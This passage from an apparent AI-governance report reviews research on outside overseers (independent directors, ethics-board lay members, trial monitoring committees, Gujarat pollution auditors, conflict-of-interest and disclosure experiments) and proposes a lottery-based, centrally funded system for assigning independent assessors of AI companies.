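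Dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings, and only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented. In roughly two-thirds of these cases, only one director dissented. These low rates might mean that most independent directors are timid, but the records also omit any plan that managers dropped because they expected opposition.

To learn who dissents, Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal. They voted at the same company on the same day, so only differences between the directors could explain the split. Younger directors and well-known directors dissented more often. Both groups have more to gain from a reputation for diligence, or more to lose from a scandal.

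An independent director in China serves a three-year term and may serve only one more at the same company. Directors in their first term dissented less than those in their second, presumably because they still hoped for reappointment, though the difference could also arise because second-term directors know the company better. The finding suggests that an AI company should give its advisers one long term instead of a short one that management can renew.

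Dissent seldom stopped a proposal, but people outside the boardroom learned from it. The company's share price fell by 2.6% on average around the disclosure, and press coverage rose to more than four times its usual level. Banks then lent the company less, and regulators took more enforcement action. Dissenters gained more seats on other boards and were less likely to be punished when the company was found to have broken the rules.

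*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese boards, found instead that vigilant directors were not rewarded in the long run, perhaps because controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat and prefer someone undemanding. This study examines critical opinions that independent directors issue, whereas Jiang and colleagues examine votes. An outsider on an AI board could reasonably expect either outcome. The field has few companies, which makes a reputation as a troublemaker damaging, but journalists and regulators watch it closely.

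Chinese companies also differ from AI companies in that their largest shareholder is often the state, and much of the dissent on their boards concerned deals between the company and its owners. But lost votes had consequences because the dissents were published, and that does not depend on Chinese law in particular, since any company could promise to publish its outsiders' dissents.

### The unaffiliated member of a research ethics committee

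American hospitals and universities have long had to include outsiders in decisions about research. An institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee, must approve most federally funded studies on people before they start, and the institution's managers cannot override a refusal. Each board must have at least one member with no other affiliation with the institution and no close relative there, and at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. One person may fill both roles.

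So the outsider belongs to a body with binding authority, which few AI advisers do. *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members* (Sengupta and Lo, 2003) reports interviews with 32 such members from 11 boards at leading medical centres. Of those interviewed, 94% described good experiences with the scientists on their board, but 88% had at times felt intimidated or disrespected by them. Almost half called the lack of training a problem.

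A committee would not easily intimidate these lay members. According to *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* (2003), a news report on the same survey, 72% held graduate or professional degrees, and they had served for more than eight years on average. Only seven of the 32 had received a formal introduction to the work, which might have been an hour's conversation. One member, who knew something about the drug under discussion, asked whether two patients might have reacted badly because they hadn't taken it as instructed. He said colleagues looked at him "like you just landed from Krypton" and the conversation moved on. Some members believed the board tolerated them only because federal rules required their presence.

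When asked what they contributed, 94% of the members named simpler consent forms, which tell patients what they are agreeing to. This is useful because a doctor who knows every term cannot easily judge what a patient will understand. But simplifying the forms only changes how the board explains a study, and the scientists still decide whether the study should take place.

For *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions between 2007 and 2009. They were mainly chairs and administrators rather than outside members, and only one of the members he recruited was a nonscientist. Many interviewees did not know whom outside members were supposed to represent. Practice varied between boards, even within one hospital. Some boards limited outside members to reading consent forms, while others let them lead the review of a study. One board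 gave their opinion extra weight and postponed a study if they found its consent form unclear.

His interviews also show that a formal definition of independence may exclude few conflicts of interest. One community member had been the board's administrator and then its chair, and now managed the office of a small research company whose studies the same board reviewed. On another board, clergymen praised the studies in church and helped recruit patients, so they were involved in the work they were meant to judge. Insiders also have ties to the companies behind research. According to a Commonwealth Fund summary of a 2003 survey, almost half of the medical school faculty on such boards worked as consultants to industry.

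Studies of actual meetings are a useful check on interviews, which record what people remember and are willing to admit. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) found that outside members seldom led a review and hesitated to do so. They were less active than other members when assigned the same supporting role, but when they had no assigned role, they contributed markedly more than usual and concentrated on what the consent form disclosed. They seemed to offer a nonscientist's view of a study more than the view of any community.

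Insiders can be silent too, however. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that in board meetings at eight large medical centres, the chair and the members assigned to review a study did most of the talking, while the others said little. An outsider who wants influence on such a board may therefore need an assigned task more than encouragement to speak.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world, several of which found the same dominance of scientists. Nonscientists on ethics boards tended to describe themselves by the expertise they lacked, while members of separate community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own community. The difference may come from the job description as much as from the people. A teacher who joins an AI company's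 board as "a member of the public" may defer to the engineers, but one who is asked how pupils will misuse a chatbot can tell them something they don't know.

None of this research establishes whether outside members protect patients. Every American board must have one, so there are no boards without one for comparison, and researchers have mostly asked about experiences instead of counting harm. Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence on which membership or training makes a board effective. The interviews support the narrower conclusion that a seat on a powerful committee does not by itself give a newcomer influence over experts.

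### Trial monitors who know more than the sponsor

Unlike most outside members, those who monitor a large drug trial have more information than the company that pays for it. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug and who is receiving the alternative, and the company is not supposed to know either. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, watches for harm while the trial is running. A separate statistician sorts the results by treatment and shows them to the committee in a closed session. The company's staff see only combined figures, such as the total number of deaths.

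The secrecy protects the trial, because a company that saw early results might change the study to favour its drug, and doctors who heard rumours might stop enrolling patients. Secrecy also removes the central problem in the friendly-boards model, because managers cannot withhold a comparison they have not seen.

Committees adopt statistical rules before the results arrive, because chance will sooner or later produce an impressive difference. If a committee checks a useless drug once at the common 5% threshold, it has a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the drug has an effect. If it checks five times as the data accumulate and stops at the first apparent success, the risk rises to about 14%. A widely used rule that the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979 prevents this increase by requiring very strong evidence at the first check and gradually less at later ones. Members still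 use judgement, particularly about harm, but they start from a written standard that the sponsor has seen and accepted.

The arrangement can save lives. In the late 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, expecting to prevent sudden death. The US government's Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs did so. In 1989 its monitoring committee recommended stopping two of them, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking them were dying more often. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The investigators had expected the drugs to help, and they might have attributed the deaths to heart disease if no one had compared the two groups.

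A monitoring committee can usually only recommend, and a commercial sponsor often chooses and pays its members. One example is Merck's trial of its painkiller Vioxx, which compared the drug with an older one, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. By November 1999 the monitoring committee knew that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or suffered serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. It let the trial continue but asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart results. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chair and his wife had owned about $73,000 of Merck shares, and that he had agreed to consult for the company at $5,000 a day.

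The conflict does not prove that the chair's judgement was biased. The trial had no placebo group, so the committee could not tell whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it, and other members agreed to continue the trial. But people who rely on a committee they cannot observe can be reassured only by its members' independence, which the conflict gave them good reason to doubt. In September 2004 the monitoring committee of a later trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo recommended stopping the trial because of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide within days.

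The contrast between the two trials also shows how much a committee depends on the design of the study. Members see the results before the sponsor does, but the sponsor has already decided which drugs to compare, in which patients and for how long, so the committee cannot find a harm that the trial was not designed to detect.

### Applying the results to AI companies

Like the friendly-boards model, the company studies measure success by what matters to shareholders. If an outside director persuaded an AI company to hold back a profitable but dangerous model, Duchin and colleagues' method would count the lower profits as a failure. Coles and colleagues' results on dismissal and pay are more relevant to AI because they concern whether directors restrain the chief executive. But a board that is strict with a chief executive about the share price may still be indifferent to public safety.

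The medical committees aim to prevent harm, but they have support that AI overseers mostly lack. Federal rules require an ethics board to include an outsider, and a hospital that abolished the seat would risk its research funding. The law requires monitoring committees only for certain trials, such as emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but regulators' guidance and long custom have made them normal in large trials. Among AI companies, OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to having such support, since its powers rest partly on agreements with two attorneys general.

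Medical committees and AI boards have a greater difference in their methods. A monitoring committee compares deaths in two randomly assigned groups. An AI company has no comparable world without its model to serve as a control group, and the worst outcomes may produce no early cases to count. Ajeya Cotra's complaint that AI evaluators lack settled ways to measure the risk of losing control applies here, because a committee cannot adopt a stopping rule in advance if nobody agrees on what to measure.

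For some narrower dangers, AI companies could also let the safety committee see results before managers do. Developers will inevitably know a lot about a model they train every day, but they do not have to see every test of it. An outside group could write a set of questions on, for example, building biological weapons, keep them secret and run them at fixed points during training. It would send the scores to the safety committee before the product team, and the company would agree beforehand on a score at which work would stop. Managers could not then choose which results the committee sees or train the model on the questions. They would still control which version of the model the outsiders test, much as Merck controlled what its trial compared.

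## Experiments on who appoints and pays the outsider

The company that sponsors a drug trial often chooses the committee that monitors it, and nobody can rerun the trial with a committee chosen by someone else to compare the results. Researchers came close to such a comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists their experiment among the few empirical tests of alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

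### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which should visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. The rules look strict because audit teams must renew their certification every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can bar an auditor who files false reports.

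Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800. At the price plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it hardly used them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to use an auditor chosen by lottery, who received a flat $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay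 depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Lottery, central fund and repeat checks |
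|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for soot and dust just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for soot and dust just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of audit readings within the limit over repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Actual pollution did not cluster in that range, so auditors were evidently inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and closed about 70% of the average gap between reported and actual pollution.

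Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (15 of 34 in the second year). These firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a change of that size would be roughly 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The reduction was clearest for water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

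The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were just above the limit. Plants had reason to care about honest audits because the regulator could act on them. An AI company that can ignore an honest report has less reason to change anything.

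### Four changes in one package

Duflo and colleagues introduced the lottery, the central fund and the repeat checks together because they had too few plants to test each separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether it matters more who appoints an auditor or who pays, or whether the repeat checks would have worked on their own.

Pollution readings in the audits rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges unexpectedly checked one of the firms' clients in that group. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

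Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant still chooses its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks the readings. An auditor assigned by lottery can still take a bribe if nobody checks, and one who receives a higher fee can keep the money without doing more work. This argument is persuasive, and it is a reason not to copy only the cheapest part.

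The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might have begun to collude with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Biased judgement without a bribe

An auditor in Gujarat who made up a reading presumably knew it was false, but *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied people who may have believed their own biased judgements.

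In one experiment, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five difficult cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but nobody's job or fee depended on the answer. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and their consent form mentioned bias.

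In a second experiment, 112 people were split into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about the company. After advising their clients, the agents gave a private estimate of the company's value that the clients never saw. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had shifted their estimates, the agents accounted for only about $1 million of this $7.8 million gap.

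The gap did not clearly depend on whether agents earned a fixed fee, a share of the result or the chance of future work. A third experiment found no clear difference between agents who had never met their clients and those who had chatted with them for a few minutes. Each of these two experiments could easily have missed a real effect, because it divided 56 agents among six conditions, or about nine per condition. A few minutes of conversation is also too little to test the effect of friendship. Still, the results suggest that bias can remain after a company removes the financial reward. For example, Transluce charges OpenAI no fee, but that alone does not guarantee that its judgement will be neutral.

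As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, the agents may simply have wanted their private estimates to match the advice they had just given. That would still be a problem for an adviser on AI who helps a company design a safety policy and is then asked to judge it. People can overcome this problem, as Axon's board did when it designed the safeguards for a Taser drone trial and then voted against the trial. A company could avoid the risk by having one group of outsiders help design a policy and a different group evaluate it.

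Moore and colleagues doubt that the threat of punishment does much against a bias that people do not notice. The Gujarat results do not contradict this, because repeat checks can stop an auditor from making up a reading but may not stop one who sincerely interprets ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. AI evaluators face both problems. They run tests that others could repeat, and they also judge what the results mean for risks that nobody can yet measure.

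### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy by asking participants to guess the value of the coins in a jar. Participants saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but they had help from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

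Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20. When participants learned how the second group was paid, those advisers raised their suggestions to about $24. The participants discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. According to Cain and colleagues, some advisers exaggerated more because they expected participants to discount the advice, and some felt that a warning made exaggeration fair.

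Later studies partly support this finding. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found the effect again with house prices. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. Disclosure could still make the problem worse. The paper also concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

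Other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that the laboratory evidence is divided, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain helped produce the original result and so has some stake in it, but the argument is reasonable, because real advisers with a conflict rarely lie outright and listeners cannot tell how much to discount their advice.

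Readers of AI evaluations have the same difficulty. METR's disclosure of its staff's social ties is more useful than silence, but readers still can't tell how much, if at all, those ties changed METR's estimate of a risk. The Gujarat researchers could measure the bias because they had a second set of readings. Disclosure should therefore accompany an independent check where one is possible, rather than replace it.

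### Expert panels and public trust

Even biased or powerless outsiders can be useful to a company if they make the public trust it more. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked 93 American Facebook users about decisions to remove or keep controversial posts. Each participant saw four decisions, attributed at random to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users. Whether the post stayed up was also random. Participants rated each decision-maker on trust, fairness and similar qualities, for a total of 5 to 25 points.

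The expert panel scored about 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 higher than the jury. It also scored about one point higher than the contractor, but that difference could have been due to chance. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do best, because it is independent and democratic. But participants worried that ordinary users would apply their own prejudices, and they valued the experts' training. Independence seemed to matter little, since only 8% of those who considered the expert panel the most impartial gave its independence from Facebook as a reason.

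Participants knew very little about the experts, including how Facebook would choose them. One asked what the experts were experts in. The label "expert" alone raised the average score, which would benefit a company that wants a board mainly for its members' titles.

However, a panel cannot make up for a decision that people dislike. Participants' agreement with the decision made a difference of up to 7.4 points, about four times the advantage of experts over an algorithm. Approval from OpenAI's well-being council would probably have done little to reassure people who objected to an erotic chatbot.

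In Pan and colleagues' experiment, every panel made the final decision, so the experiment did not test whether people care about a panel's power. Researchers could test this directly for AI companies by describing the same product launch to every participant and varying only whether outside experts had no role, gave advice or could have stopped the launch. If participants trusted the company equally whether the experts only gave advice or could have stopped the launch, they would be giving it credit for expertise without considering how much power the experts had.

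*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a related survey experiment on who should regulate AI. Respondents who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government authority over private authority. Trust was not randomly assigned, so this does not show that gaining people's trust would reduce their support for regulation. But it suggests why a company might hope for that effect, and it fits Wagner's concern that ethical self-regulation can serve as a way to escape the law.

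### Why a powerless panel can be worth its cost

A company has an incentive to appoint a powerless panel when the public rewards it for having outsiders but does not notice what they can do. In an invented example, an expert panel brings a company trust worth 3, whether or not the panel has a veto. Running either kind of panel costs 1, and a veto costs another 2 in blocked launches. The company therefore gains 2 from a panel without a veto and nothing from a panel with one.

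Now suppose the public learns to tell a powerless panel from one with a veto, and gives the company credit worth only 0.5 for the first but 4 for the second. The company would then lose 0.5 on a powerless panel and gain 1 from one with a veto, even though its motives have not changed.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that developers could pick especially favourable auditors, which could give the public an unjustified impression of a model's risks. If people see only that an outside organisation approved a model, the company benefits as much from a lenient assessor's approval as from a strict one's, and the lenient assessor is easier to deal with. Assigning assessors by lottery takes the choice away from the company.

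### A lottery for AI assessors

Laws that require outside audits of technology companies may still let the companies choose the auditor. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large platforms appoint their own auditors, subject to rules on independence. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether an accounting firm that also audited Meta's or Google's finances would hesitate to criticise that company's recommendation systems.

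AI companies could adopt the Gujarat design in five steps:

1. Several companies pay a fixed annual amount into a fund, whatever the assessors find.
2. The fund keeps a list of qualified assessors, excludes those with close ties to a company, and draws one by lot from the rest.
3. The assessor receives a flat fee that covers the full cost of the work.
4. A second team repeats a random fifth of the tests, and the first team does not know which ones.
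5. The results go to a body that can delay a release, such as OpenAI's safety committee, as well as to the company.

Repeat checks of an AI model would be easier in one respect than those in Gujarat, where a factory's pollution could change between visits. A company can save an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same test on it. The model may answer the same question differently each time, but the teams can ask it enough times to allow for that.

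The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy. It makes sense for a test with a numerical score, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but would work badly for a judgement such as whether the risk of catastrophe is low. A second team can't settle that question by repeating the assessment, so a bonus for agreement would reward assessors for guessing what the other team will say, and they would often guess correctly in a field where most people know one another.

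Appointments made by the draw would also last longer than Gujarat's. A pollution auditor can learn what to measure at a new factory within a day, but an AI assessor may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to get to know a client. A single three-year term that the company could not cut short would give the assessor that time.

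#### Few qualified people

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that specialised organisations and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of these organisations focus on particular risks, so a lottery between Apollo Research and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, would often assign the wrong one. Excluding people with conflicts of interest would leave even fewer candidates, because many experts own shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar only the lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company and require others on the team to disclose theirs. This keeps more experts available, but the research on disclosure gives reason for caution.

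If only two organisations can do a particular job, a company knows it will get one of them. The lottery still stops it from always choosing the friendlier one, but neither assessor has much fear of losing work to a better competitor. Steady money from a central fund might give new organisations a reason to train people.

#### Secrecy

A company that chooses its assessor can pick people it trusts with its secrets. A lottery might force it to admit an organisation that recently worked for a competitor or has weak security. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that private auditors appointed by a public body would have fewer conflicts of interest, but warns of delays, poorer access to evidence and the possible need for security clearances.

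The fund could run security checks on candidates before listing them and let each company reject one name per draw without giving a reason. This would protect the company from a serious problem without letting it choose the outsider, provided the list was long enough. If the list had two names instead of ten, the company could choose one by rejecting the other.

#### Nobody to run the fund

In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and ran the lottery, while the regulator supplied the authority. AI has no obvious equivalent. AI Evaluator Forum sets standards for assessments, but assessors such as METR and Transluce founded it, so if it ran the lottery, it would be distributing work among its own members. A fund that depended on voluntary payments from a few companies could also collapse if two of them objected to a report.

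*Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or an accreditation body choose auditors, or paying them from a central fund. It also proposes an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The board would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed American companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* also supports such a board and mentions a compulsory industry levy as one way to pay auditors, but does not yet recommend a particular method.

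A company could run a smaller experiment without waiting for a law. OpenAI already works with four assessors, and it could ask a university to pick one of them at random to repeat part of another's tests. If several companies did this for a few dozen assessments, but chose the assessor themselves in a random half of the cases, researchers could compare the reports to learn whether the power to appoint matters on its own, which the Gujarat experiment could not show.
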